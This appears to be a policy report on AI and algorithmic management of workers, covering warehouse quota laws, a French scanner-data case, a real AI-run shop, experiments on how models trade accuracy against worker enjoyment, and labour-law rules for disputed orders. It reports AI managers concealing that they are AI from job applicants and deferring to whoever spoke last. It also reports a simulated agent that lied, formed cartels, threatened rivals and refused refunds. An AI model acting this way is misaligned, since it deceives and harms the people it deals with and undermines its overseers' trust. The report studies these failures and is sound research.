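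The penalties are small for a company of this size. The committee reported that Amazon made $36.9 billion in profit in 2023, so the California fine equaled about an hour and a half of profit. Federal safety fines are smaller. The maximum for a serious violation was just over $16,000, and the proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years totaled less than $300,000.

It is hard to judge from the injury figures whether the laws have made warehouses safer. Amazon's injury rate fell from 7.64 in 2021, just before California's law took effect, to 6.54 in 2023, but these are national figures, and most states had no such law. The rate had also been just as low in 2020. Comparing similar warehouses in states with and without a quota law, before and after it took effect, would be more informative.

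A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would extend disclosure and the ban on dangerous quotas to the whole country and require a national ergonomics standard. Senator Markey and three other senators introduced it in May 2024, and a bipartisan version followed that September, according to Markey's office (2024).

### The French scanner case

In France, the dispute was about the data rather than the target. The data-protection regulator, CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019 after press reports about the company's practices. It also received complaints from several employees. The two sites had 2,714 employees and over 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. In December 2023, CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million.

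In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL says it considered three of the indicators calculated from scanner data unlawful. One recorded when a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more, and another recorded gaps of one to ten minutes. CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every interruption, however short. The third, "Stow Machine Gun", flagged an error when somebody scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. CNIL also thought it excessive to keep all of this data on every worker for 31 days, when weekly totals would be enough to assess and train people.

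France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, disagreed with CNIL about all three indicators in December 2025 and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land reports that the court found the 1.25-second indicator existed to catch storage mistakes and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed. The court accepted the idle-time indicator because that indicator ignored shorter pauses, and the short-gap indicator because it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But it agreed with CNIL that Amazon hadn't justified keeping the data for 31 days.

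Even if CNIL had won completely, the workers would have kept the same targets. The regulator expressly accepted that Amazon's demanding performance goals could justify a scanner system. This is an example of the gap Aloisi and De Stefano describe, where a system can satisfy data-protection law and still require too much of workers.

The limit on storage could still help workers. Some of the people who spoke to the Senate committee had to explain idle time days or weeks later, when they could hardly remember what they had been doing. A supervisor who has only weekly totals can't ask about 20 minutes on a Tuesday three weeks ago. But workers sometimes need old data themselves. The Shipt audit would have been impossible without months of pay records, and a picker who wants to show that a rate was unreachable might need a month of scans. In principle, deleting the company's copy but letting workers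 keep their own would deal with both problems.

### Why a quiet warehouse may not be a contented one

Shakopee was unusual. Cheon and Erickson heard plenty of complaints from the Amazon workers they studied but found little evidence of collective action. They suggest that tracking people individually encourages them to respond individually, and that the company's efforts to monitor and thwart unions may discourage organising. Workstations were far apart and the pace left little time to talk, so workers mostly learned how the system worked from strangers online. The researchers contrast this with a study in which a small group of workers coordinated slowdowns, helped by a shared understanding of their situation.

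The researchers also had difficulty finding interviewees. Many of the workers they approached refused to believe that the interviewer had no connection with Amazon, mentioned their non-disclosure agreements, or said they had no energy left to talk, even for payment. People who are too wary or too tired for a confidential interview with an academic are unlikely to put their names on a petition to the company.

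Instead, they find small ways around the system. Besides the tricks with printed barcodes and piles of books, some pickers opened a menu on their screen before going to the toilet to stop the software counting the time since their last scan. Others left an item almost finished before a break and scanned it as soon as they came back, to gain a little extra rest. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes such games as a way to subvert metrics while appearing to comply. Companies notice some of them. An indicator that flags scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, whatever its official purpose, could also catch a stower who scans the same book ten times in a row.

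Burawoy, the sociologist whose factory study Cheon and Erickson draw on, thought that workers who play a work game come to consent to its rules, because nobody can try to win and question the rules at the same time. He noticed this in himself when he became so absorbed in beating the quota that he cooperated with a management he believed was exploiting him. This may help explain why people put up with a harsh rate for years, but it is a weak form of consent. The picker with the printed barcodes told the researchers that she used a lot of tricks because she was worried about her rate. A worker in her position may accept that the rate will be enforced and still think it is unfair.

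## How do current AI models behave when they manage people?

Unlike the software at Shipt and Amazon, a language-model manager can act on a complaint before any human knows about it. The best-documented one with real staff runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. It has already dismissed an employee, which the shop's owner believes is the first time an AI manager has fired a human.

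### How Luna ran the shop

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a $100,000 budget and an instruction to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card.

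Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude, but reports disagree about the version. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, name Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models. Luna seems more likely to have been running Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, because The Star quotes the lab's own post of 14 August.

Luna advertised for staff on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed people by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, explaining that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good candidates. That is a narrow reading of the honesty Anthropic asks of Claude, since most people would want to know this about a future boss.

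The workers have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections, according to Fortune (2026). Luna still had a lot of freedom day to day. In an April post, *On Running a Real Business* (Andon Market), the agent wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, including changes to staff schedules, mostly without human input. It asked the humans it calls "the Board" for help when a tool broke, when it lacked some ability or when it was unsure about strategy, but it didn't list staff complaints as a reason to ask. Asked whether it could fire people, Luna wrote "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly".

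In practice, Luna was a very lenient boss. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a second-hand account of the lab's research, says that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. One of Luna's employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

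Leniency didn't always help the staff. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. TechFeed notes that this may have broken California labour law, which can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day. Luna later wrote, as quoted by LobsterBlog, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." Rules on rest and overtime exist partly because people who need money will agree to work too much. If the pickers in the warehouse example asked to skip their breaks and go home early, a manager like Luna might well agree.

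Staff could also be stuck when Luna wasn't available. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors received the mugs after about two weeks of emails, and the mugs were broken. An employee with an urgent safety objection might have had the same trouble finding someone who could act on it.

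### The dismissal

Six days before it hired anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. TechFeed mentions other problems, such as buying personal snacks on the company card and leaving the shop floor without permission.

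Luna didn't apply its own policy because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Mona, the café's agent, had a similar problem with bread orders. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in Brooks's report for the Associated Press that the agent lost track of past orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. For the same reason, an AI manager facing a protest might promise on Wednesday to keep the old rate until the site manager decides, and have no record of the promise a few weeks later.

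The lab eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the employee was really the right fit. Luna found the policy but at first proposed only a warning. A human at the lab pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. After reading the whole record, Luna recommended dismissal, and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Luna had advised them to do it in a conversation.

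The accounts conflict on whether Luna itself had warned the employee. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training, while LobsterBlog claims that Luna told every late employee "no worries". The two accounts may describe different periods. The difference affects whether the dismissal was fair, because an employee who hears "no worries" for weeks could reasonably think lateness is acceptable.

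It is also hard to say how far the decision was Luna's. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* attributes the move from a warning to dismissal to further prompting by the human manager, and asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" already suggests an answer. Luna was lenient while it was hearing mainly from the staff, and became strict after hearing from the lab. It may have changed course because it finally had the facts, or because it tends to agree with whoever spoke last. In a dispute over a work rate, a manager with that tendency could side with the pickers, then switch sides after hearing from the site manager.

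Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. According to The Star, the lab concluded that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict as Luna and that weaker ones would have been more hesitant. After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an old model known for flattering its users, wouldn't fire the employee, the lab tested it too. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

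Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of doing so in all three runs (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Unless the lab varied its prompts, we also can't tell from the replays whether a model is a firm manager or is good at working out what the lab wants.

Andon Labs' hiring tests suggest that the models weren't consistently strict. Luna wanted to replace the dismissed employee with a candidate who had several warning signs, and so did the models in all 21 replays. They treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After the lab reminded them what had gone wrong with the previous employee, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's referees, but it still arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the candidate, as did the models in 17 of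 the 21 replays. The lab eventually required at least one reference, and the candidate didn't get the job.

### How much weight models give to a worker's experience

The Andon Market case doesn't show how Luna would balance its staff's wishes against a target, because Luna granted nearly everything they asked for despite its one target, profit. The November 2026 study *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* measures this balance directly by having people and language models assign projects to a human or an AI worker.

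The researchers ran two preregistered experiments with 800 people in total, and gave nearly the same instructions to 21 language models from seven families. Both knew each worker's expected accuracy and the human's expected enjoyment, relative to that person's other work. The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

Chance of assigning the human = σ(*a* + *b* × accuracy gap + *c* × enjoyment)

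The accuracy gap is the human's expected accuracy minus the AI's, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The exchange rate *b*/*c* is the number of points of enjoyment needed to make up for one point of lost accuracy, so a higher rate means enjoyment counts for less.

In the first experiment, the researchers didn't say how important the projects were, and people's exchange rate was about 3.5. In the second, they labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes.

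| Stakes | People's exchange rate | Enjoyment needed to offset 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 35 |
| Low | 2.96 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 |

Most models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but they varied a lot. In the first experiment, 13 of the 21 models had an exchange rate significantly different from people's. Eight gave enjoyment less weight than people did, with rates of up to about 25, and the other five gave it more.

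People also cared more about sparing workers unpleasant tasks than about giving them pleasant ones. Six of the models had the opposite bias. That would be a bad trait in a manager facing a protest, since workers mostly protest things they find unpleasant.

The stakes label affected the models much more than it affected people. From low to high stakes, people's exchange rate rose by about 3 points, while the models' rose by a median of 18. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Eleven models had an exchange rate above 20 at high stakes, so even the experiment's smallest accuracy gap, five points, would take more than 100 points of enjoyment to offset, and the scale stopped at 100. Some models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker for high-stakes projects.

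More careful thinking doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers could measure the length of the reasoning text for ten of the models, and nine of those wrote less for high-stakes projects than for low-stakes ones.

If this carries over to real workplaces, a company could get a much harsher manager just by describing every order as critical, without telling it to ignore the staff. The same model might be more considerate than a human when assigning low-stakes work, such as tidying the stockroom, but less considerate when assigning high-stakes work, such as loading the evening lorry. However, nobody in the experiment objected to anything. The worker's feelings were represented by a number, and the worst outcome was a dull or unpleasant project, so a model that disregards boredom when the stakes are high may still take an injury seriously.

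### Giving in too easily and pressing on too hard

An AI manager could fail in two opposite ways when somebody objects. It could give in to whoever complains, whether or not the complaint is sound (excessive yielding), or press on with the goal despite a sound objection (excessive persistence).

Most of the evidence of yielding comes from real shops. Besides Luna and Mona, the examples include Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees in a project with Andon Labs. Mischievous employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model. The Next Web reports that sales improved with newer models and better tools, but Anthropic still found the later versions worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

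Yielding can be expensive, but it is hard to say how much it cost Andon Market. LobsterBlog puts the shop's balance at $61,186 after five months. Generous pay and unplanned closures probably contributed, but so did ordinary mistakes. For instance, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale.

The best evidence that models persist despite objections comes from a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs had several models run in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other AI the lab had tested, but Gizmodo reports that it also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. The people it mistreated were imaginary customers and competitors, so this is only indirect evidence about how it would treat staff. The refusals are still relevant because a customer who asks for a refund is making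 a complaint, and Opus 5 put making money ahead of resolving it.

So models from the same family can fail in either direction, and training may be part of the reason. Opus 4.8 earned less in the simulation than the earlier Opus 4.6. Andon Labs attributes this to Anthropic removing some training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents that had also encouraged dishonest dealing. If Opus 4.8 was running Andon Market, this might help explain why Luna was so easygoing. Petersson told reporters that a human manager would have fired the late employee much earlier, but also worried that companies are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

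Another Andon Labs test apparently measured which side models take when staff and business interests conflict. According to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. Even if these figures are right, they don't measure how well the models manage. A manager could side with employees in half of all cases and be wrong every time, if it backed them on trivial matters and backed the business on dangerous ones.

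*ManagerBench* (2025) addresses this problem with two sets of scenarios. In the first, a model has to choose between achieving an operational goal and keeping people safe. The second is a control set, in which any harm is trivial and the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. A model that always takes the cautious option will do well only on the first set, and one that always pursues the goal will do well only on the second, so only a model that responds to the seriousness of the harm can do well on both.

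The benchmark allows only two options so that a model's choice shows its priorities. This makes the results easy to interpret but leaves out much of what a manager can do. In the dispute over the rate of 115, a model could pause the order, ask the site manager or send somebody to check the trolleys. A forced choice between output and safety doesn't test whether it would think of any of these.

### What a test of collective objection could look like

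None of these cases or experiments involves workers objecting as a group, and no published test seems to have put a language model in charge of a group that then protested. The closest real case is probably ClueBot, a program that removes Wikipedia edits it classifies as vandalism. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) studied weeks of public debate from when ClueBot was awaiting approval. The program was catching about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it sometimes overruled the volunteers who write the encyclopedia, and they objected. Its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments.

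Wikipedia's editors got far more than Shipt's workers did, perhaps because the editors objected while the program still needed approval. But it was the developers who listened to them, so the case doesn't show how a model would respond to the objections itself.

A simulation of the warehouse dispute could test this fairly easily. The model would raise the 60 pickers' rate to 115 and receive their statement two days later. The researchers would vary three things.

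| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Number of signatures | 1, 6, 20, 41 or 60 |
| Reason given | None; a danger that somebody can check; lack of consultation; pay |
| Employer's instruction | Nothing about protests; keep the rate at 115; pause any new rate if a third of the shift objects |

This makes 60 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 1,200 runs per model. Each number of signatures would appear in 240 runs, enough to estimate to within about six percentage points how often the model pauses the order. The estimate for any single combination would be accurate only to within about 22 points.

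The researchers should record which of the four responses the model chooses, based on what it does rather than what it writes, because it can reply sympathetically and still leave the target unchanged. To tell a pause from a deferral, they would have to check whether the model treats the matter as still open or tells the pickers that their request is final.

Like ManagerBench, the test would need a control. The same pickers could ask the manager to stop checking the forklifts' brakes each morning because the checks delay the start of their shift. A model that responds to reasons would escalate one picker's report that the trolleys are missing, but wouldn't cancel the brake checks even if all 60 asked. A model that yields too easily would cancel them once enough pickers asked. One that persists too much would keep the rate at 115 and never report the missing trolleys.

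Andon Market suggests some further variations. The site manager and the pickers could take turns having the last word, to test whether the model agrees with the most recent speaker. The safety rules could appear weeks before the dispute, among thousands of routine messages, to test whether the model still applies them without a reminder. Describing the evening lorry as "high stakes" in half of the runs would test whether the effect from the task-allocation experiment extends to protests. The simulation could also continue for a week after the statement, to show whether the signers start getting worse shifts.

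A model may recognise a simulation as a test and behave better than usual. A simulation also leaves out how real workers react to the manager. A follow-up with paid participants could measure those reactions, but it shouldn't rely on counting protests. Dong and colleagues found that people accepted lower pay from an AI manager without feeling less fairly treated, so participants might not protest even when the terms are bad. The researchers would need to set some work rates that they already know are too high and ask each participant privately what they think of them.

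## Should the disputed order stand while the objection is settled?

The site manager may need a week to look into the pickers' statement, and 60 people need an interim rule for how fast to work until then. Employers, unions and courts developed several such rules long before software set work targets, and the rules differ. Unionised workers in the United States generally have to follow a disputed order and complain afterwards, while in some Swedish disputes the union's view holds until a court rules.

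The choice also affects how fast a dispute ends. If the rate stays at 115 during the inquiry, the company gains output every day and has little reason to hurry, whereas the pickers benefit from delay if the rate goes back to 100.

### Obey now, grieve later

The American rule goes back to Harry Shulman, a Yale law professor who arbitrated disputes between Ford and its union, issuing rulings that both sides had agreed to accept. In 1944 he ruled that an employee who thinks an order breaks the union contract must normally carry it out and then file a grievance, a formal complaint under that contract. He argued that production can't wait for the grievance procedure to finish, and that the people responsible for production need the authority to direct it until then. The procedure can also compensate employees if the order was wrong. Shulman made exceptions for orders that are unlawful or involve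 an unusual health hazard.

In a large plant, thousands of people each do a small part of the job. Shulman (1955), in *Reason, Contract, and Law in Labor Relations*, pointed out that one worker's trip to the toilet can hold up a hundred others unless the company plans for it. If anyone could suspend an order by disputing it, small disagreements could also hold up many people.

In *Some Comments on Obscenities, Health and Safety, and Workplace Values*, the law professor and arbitrator Robert Rabin (1985) reread the 1944 ruling and found it narrower than its reputation. Ford had suspended a union representative for four days for telling other workers not to do jobs outside their normal duties. Rabin notes that the war effort needed what the plant made and that a recent disturbance had blocked two of its gates. Two years later, after the war, Ford dismissed some glaziers for refusing to paint.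 Shulman gave them their jobs back with full pay, because painting was clearly outside their trade and the job was not urgent. In another case, Shulman excused workers who had started an hour late because management had failed to communicate with them about something important.

Compensation is the weakest of Shulman's reasons. If a company underpays a picker, an arbitrator can order it to pay the difference later, but cannot undo a week of exhaustion. Rabin describes a skilled tradesman who refused to go on digging a useless ditch, and asks what an arbitrator could have awarded him if he had dug it first and complained afterwards. One of Rabin's suggestions is a fixed scale of damages for employees who obey improper orders. In the warehouse, the company could promise each picker $2 for every hour worked at 115 if the site manager later finds the rate too high. For 60 pickers working a 40-hour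 week, that comes to $4,800. The money wouldn't heal an injured back, but it would give the company a reason to check a rate before issuing it.

### Refusing dangerous work

*Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory who refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. The US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that bars employers from punishing workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, when they have no time to get an inspector and the employer won't fix the problem. The rule doesn't require the employer to pay them for the hours they refuse to work. Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, similarly protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent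 and serious danger.

American law also has an exception for groups. A union that has promised not to strike can still stop work solely to protect its members from immediate danger. The National Academy of Arbitrators notes that a court can't award damages for such a stoppage or order the workers back to work.

In practice, arbitrators have often asked for more proof than these rules suggest. Rabin cites a review by James Gross and Patricia Greenfield of more than 500 arbitration cases about health and safety. In only one did the arbitrator reinstate a worker because the worker had reasonably believed the job was unsafe. In about two-thirds, arbitrators wanted something closer to objective proof. These cases are over 40 years old, but the difficulty remains, because workers have to prove the danger before anyone has investigated it. Rabin once heard a case about telephone technicians who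 wouldn't climb their poles in sub-zero temperatures, and neither side could say exactly what temperature was too cold. It would be just as hard to say how many items an hour are too many.

Most of these exceptions also require immediate danger, which makes them hard to apply to a picking rate. A loose screen can kill someone today, whereas a rate of 115 may take weeks to injure a picker's back. The pickers could therefore have no right to stop work even if they are correct about the danger.

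Nyström (2020) explains in *Freedom of association and trade union activity at the workplace in Sweden* that Swedish workplaces with at least five regular employees must have an elected safety representative. The representative can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health if the employer won't remove the danger at once. The halt lasts until the national regulator decides, and the representative isn't liable for any losses it causes.

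The paper workers' union, Pappers (2024), has a form for these stops. The representative can suggest a remedy, and must state whether management already knew about the problem and what it thought. A manager signs to confirm receipt. The stop ends when the employer carries out the remedy or the regulator rules, and it applies even if the employer offers to do the dangerous job personally. An AI manager could use much of this, since it would learn from such a form what is wrong, what would fix it and when the stop ends.

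Even a strong right to stop work can go unused if people fear the consequences. Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, according to *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by the regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket, on why more people don't volunteer. Union participants in its focus groups mentioned fear of falling out with managers and colleagues, and worry that people in insecure jobs could lose them if they became known as troublemakers.

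### Keeping the old terms during talks

Another approach is to freeze existing conditions while the two sides negotiate. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz* (1962). During contract talks with a union, a company gave many employees merit raises, changed its sick-leave policy and introduced automatic wage increases without consulting the union. The Court held that changing terms under negotiation frustrates bargaining as much as a flat refusal to negotiate, even if the company isn't acting in bad faith overall. The freeze generally lasts until the talks reach a deadlock.

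This rule protects the negotiations, so it applies even when the new terms are better. An AI manager could privately offer a bonus to each of the 41 signers within minutes of reading their statement. If the company has agreed to discuss the rate with the pickers as a group, such offers would undermine the discussion just as the merit raises did.

The old terms can be hard to identify. In the example, the last undisputed rate is 100. But Amazon's expectations change every week with each team's performance, so a freeze there could mean keeping last week's number or continuing to apply the usual formula. American labour law has a similar problem when employers defend a change as their normal practice. NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023) announced a ruling that employers can't use past practice to justify discretionary changes during talks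 over a first contract or in the gap between contracts. The board, which enforces union law, was overturning its more permissive 2017 ruling. By that reasoning, a fixed formula could perhaps keep running during a dispute, but an AI manager that uses its own judgment to pick a new rate each week would have to stop doing so.

Companies sometimes agree to a freeze because enforcing a disputed rule costs too much. In *National Rejectors Industries v. United Steelworkers of America*, a company suspended 138 workers within four days for breaking its new work rules, and production fell to 30% of normal. The company then stopped enforcing the rules and offered to skip the earlier steps of the grievance procedure and go straight to arbitration, with enforcement on hold until the disputes were settled. In this report's terms, it paused the rules and escalated the dispute. None of the gig-work protests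 produced a response like this, though Shipt's workers couldn't reduce the company's output so much so quickly.

American courts can impose a freeze too. A trucking company was partly closing down and was in arbitration with its union. The Fourth Circuit (1978), a federal appeals court, stopped it from borrowing further against its assets during the arbitration. If the company had lost those assets, a later ruling for the workers might have been worth very little.

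### When the union's reading prevails

Sweden's default is close to the American one, since the employer's interpretation of an agreement normally holds until a dispute is settled. But under the Government of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976), the union's position applies until a final ruling if the two sides disagree about whether their agreement obliges a union member to do certain work.

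The employer can insist on the work if there are extraordinary reasons not to postpone it. The member then has to do it, unless the work endangers life or health or the employer ought to realise that its own interpretation is wrong. An employer who uses this exception must start negotiations immediately and go to court if they fail. If the agreement requires both local and national talks, the employer has ten days to move from local to national talks, and another ten to sue after the talks end.

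Disputes about pay work differently. The employer's interpretation applies at first. But if the employer misses a deadline, it has to pay what the union asks unless the demand is unreasonable, so it can't win by delaying.

A union can owe damages if it has no grounds for its position, but Nyström notes that a worker who refuses with the union's approval is never liable. Only the union, not a lone employee, can invoke the priority. That makes any single complaint less likely to stop the work, and means somebody has looked at the complaint before the work stops. The system doesn't seem to have overloaded the courts, since Sweden's Labour Court handles fewer than 100 cases a year and the parties usually settle disputes about existing rights by negotiation.

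The union's priority probably wouldn't apply to the dispute over 115 unless an agreement covered the rate. A Swedish employer would more likely have had to negotiate before raising the rate, because the Act requires talks before any significant change in working conditions. If those talks failed, the employer could go ahead, but the pickers would have had their say before Monday.

### Toyota's cord

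Workers on Toyota's assembly lines pull an andon cord (or, in newer versions, press a button) when they notice a problem. A light shows the team leader which station needs help, while the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that station. If the leader and the worker fix the problem by then, they cancel the alarm and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they have fixed it.

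Pulling the cord on a Toyota line alerts the team leader at once, and the line stops only if nobody resolves the problem within a short, fixed time. If the team leader ignores the cord, the line stops, whereas under "obey now, grieve later" an order stays in force when a manager ignores a complaint about it. Toyota uses this rule because a defect costs more to fix after other workers have built on top of it.

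The cord mainly deals with trouble on a particular car, but the same mechanism would work for disputes over line speed. After the pickers hand in their statement, the site manager could have until the next shift to respond. If the manager didn't respond by then, the software would put the rate back to 100.

### What carries over to an AI manager

Shulman's worry about production was partly that the plant would sit idle. In the warehouse, pausing the disputed order doesn't stop the work. The software can restore the earlier rate of 100 on all 60 screens in a second, and everyone keeps picking at a rate they managed last week. The coordination argument shows that some order has to be in force, but a rate of 100 coordinates the shift as well as 115 does.

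This won't hold for every order. If the AI manager has already booked extra lorries on the assumption that pickers will reach 115, restoring the old rate leaves the lorries half empty. An order to move the shelves would be slow to reverse. A rate is probably among the easiest things to restore.

Shulman's argument about authority carries over better to AI managers, but it doesn't rule out pausing the order, because the company can decide in advance to suspend disputed orders until the objection is settled.

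Software also creates a problem that a 1944 foreman didn't, because it can replace an order before workers have finished objecting to it. The pickers needed two days to collect their signatures. A manager that updates the rate every shift could have changed it once or twice by then, and the company could truthfully reply that the disputed order no longer exists. People who must obey first and grieve later would always be grieving about an old order. The freeze in *Katz* suggests a remedy, because it applies to subjects under negotiation. If the pickers' objection freezes the shift's rate rather than just the order of 115, the manager can't get around it by switching to 114.

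### A threshold for pausing

A simple calculation can help decide when a pause is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the order is harmful, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause. Keeping the order in force costs *p* × *H* on average. Pausing costs *C*, whether or not the order turns out to be harmful. So pausing is better when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

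In the warehouse, a week at the old rate means 60 × 15 × 40 = 36,000 fewer items. Suppose, using invented figures, that each item is worth 20 cents to the company and that an unsafe rate would cause $40,000 of injuries a week. The pause then costs $7,200, and the threshold is 7,200/40,000 = 18%.

The lower estimate of the danger, which allowed for pickers influencing one another, was 26%. At that probability, a week at 115 causes $10,400 of expected harm and gains $7,200 of output, so the manager should pause. The manager should also pause at the earlier estimate of 94%, which treated the pickers as independent, so the decision doesn't depend much on how far the pickers copied each other.

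The manager's estimate was already above the threshold before the petition, at 20%. On these figures, the company should have checked the rate before introducing it, and the petition mainly alerted the company to that mistake. If the site manager now finds everyone using the trolleys as usual, the estimate falls to about 7%, and the company can restore the rate of 115.

The threshold depends heavily on what goes into it:

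| Invented case | Cost of a week's pause | Harm avoided if the rate is unsafe | Pause if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $7,200 | $40,000 | 18% |
| Pickers would average only 105 under the new rate | $2,400 | $40,000 | 6% |
| Injuries would cost less | $7,200 | $25,000 | 29% |
| Restoring the old rate costs an extra $10,000 | $17,200 | $40,000 | 43% |
| The company counts only the injury costs it pays itself | $7,200 | $10,000 | 72% |

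If the pickers can't reach 115, as their statement suggests, the company loses less by pausing than it thinks. The row with the extra $10,000 shows why it matters so much that a setting is easy to restore. With that one-off cost, a one-week pause would no longer make sense at 26%, but a four-week pause barely would, because the cost is spread over more weeks of avoided harm.

The last row is more troubling because the company gets the extra output while the pickers bear most of the pain and perhaps much of the lost income. An AI manager that considered only its employer's costs could do the calculation correctly and still keep in force an order that does far more harm than good. The rule works only if *H* includes harm to everyone, and the company has to define it that way before the dispute starts.

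Losses on either side should count fully only if they cannot be reversed later. The company can cancel a disciplinary warning issued under a rate later found unsafe, and it may be able to recover some of the 36,000 items with overtime. It can also keep 115 as a target but suspend the warnings, much as National Rejectors stopped enforcing its rules. Pickers who find 115 comfortable could then keep working at that rate, so the pause would lose fewer items. But if the others still feel pressure to hit the number on the screen, the pause will prevent fewer injuries.

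### Where the threshold fails

Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. Doubling the injury cost to $80,000, to allow for years of back pain, would lower the threshold to 9%, but there is no obvious reason to stop at doubling. The two men in the Whirlpool case knew they should stay off the screen without estimating the value of a life. When a danger is serious and immediate, it is safer to skip the calculation and stop the work straight away. The calculation doesn't apply to unlawful orders either.

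The calculation also becomes harder when other people depend on the work. Suppose an AI manager changes the night rota at a care home and the staff object that the new shifts are too long. Going back to the old rota might leave residents without help at night. If there is a 5% chance that this would cause $200,000 of harm to residents, it adds $10,000 to the expected cost of a pause. If the other figures are the same as in the warehouse example, the expected cost of pausing is $17,200, compared with $10,400 of expected harm from continuing.

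In such a workplace neither arrangement is a safe default, so the manager should look for a third, such as bringing in temporary staff while a human reviews the rota. The city of Gothenburg has a written routine for safety stops in its disability services, with additional measures for staff who work directly with service users. It makes sense to plan such alternatives before anyone objects, because an AI manager may not be able to find cover in the middle of the night.

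Repeated objections could also turn a pause into a veto. If each new petition suspended the order for another week, the pickers could keep the rate at 100 indefinitely, costing the company $360,000 over a 50-week year. Swedish experience gives some reason to doubt that this would happen often. According to Norstedts Juridik's *Det är krig, säger chefen till skyddsombudet*, the regulator usually sided with safety representatives when they formally requested improvements, and workload was among their most frequent complaints. But these requests did not themselves stop work, and representatives probably pursued their stronger cases.

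Time limits can deal with the veto problem without making people afraid to object. The company could allow a pause of up to ten working days, which would cost it at most $14,400 in the example. If the site manager investigates and rejects the complaint with reasons, 115 returns, and another petition on the same grounds doesn't start a second pause unless it includes new facts. Fining workers for a mistaken complaint would be worse, since fear of reprisals already keeps some of them from signing.

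The deadline should bind the company as well. If the pause expired after ten days, a site manager could restore the rate of 115 by leaving the statement unread. Sweden's rule for pay disputes avoids this by making the party that misses the deadline lose its advantage. In the warehouse, the old rate would stay in force until the site manager answered. If, a week after the site manager had approved 115, the AI manager proposed 118, the pickers could object again because that would be a new increase.

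## Who should decide the dispute: managers, outside reviewers or the workers?

An interim rule applies only until somebody decides the dispute. In the warehouse example, the site manager decides it, but may be a poor judge. Amazon's low-level managers were under pressure from their own bosses over output, and a site manager who had approved the rate of 115 would be reviewing their own decision. The company could instead send the dispute to an outsider, such as an arbitrator, or let the pickers settle it.

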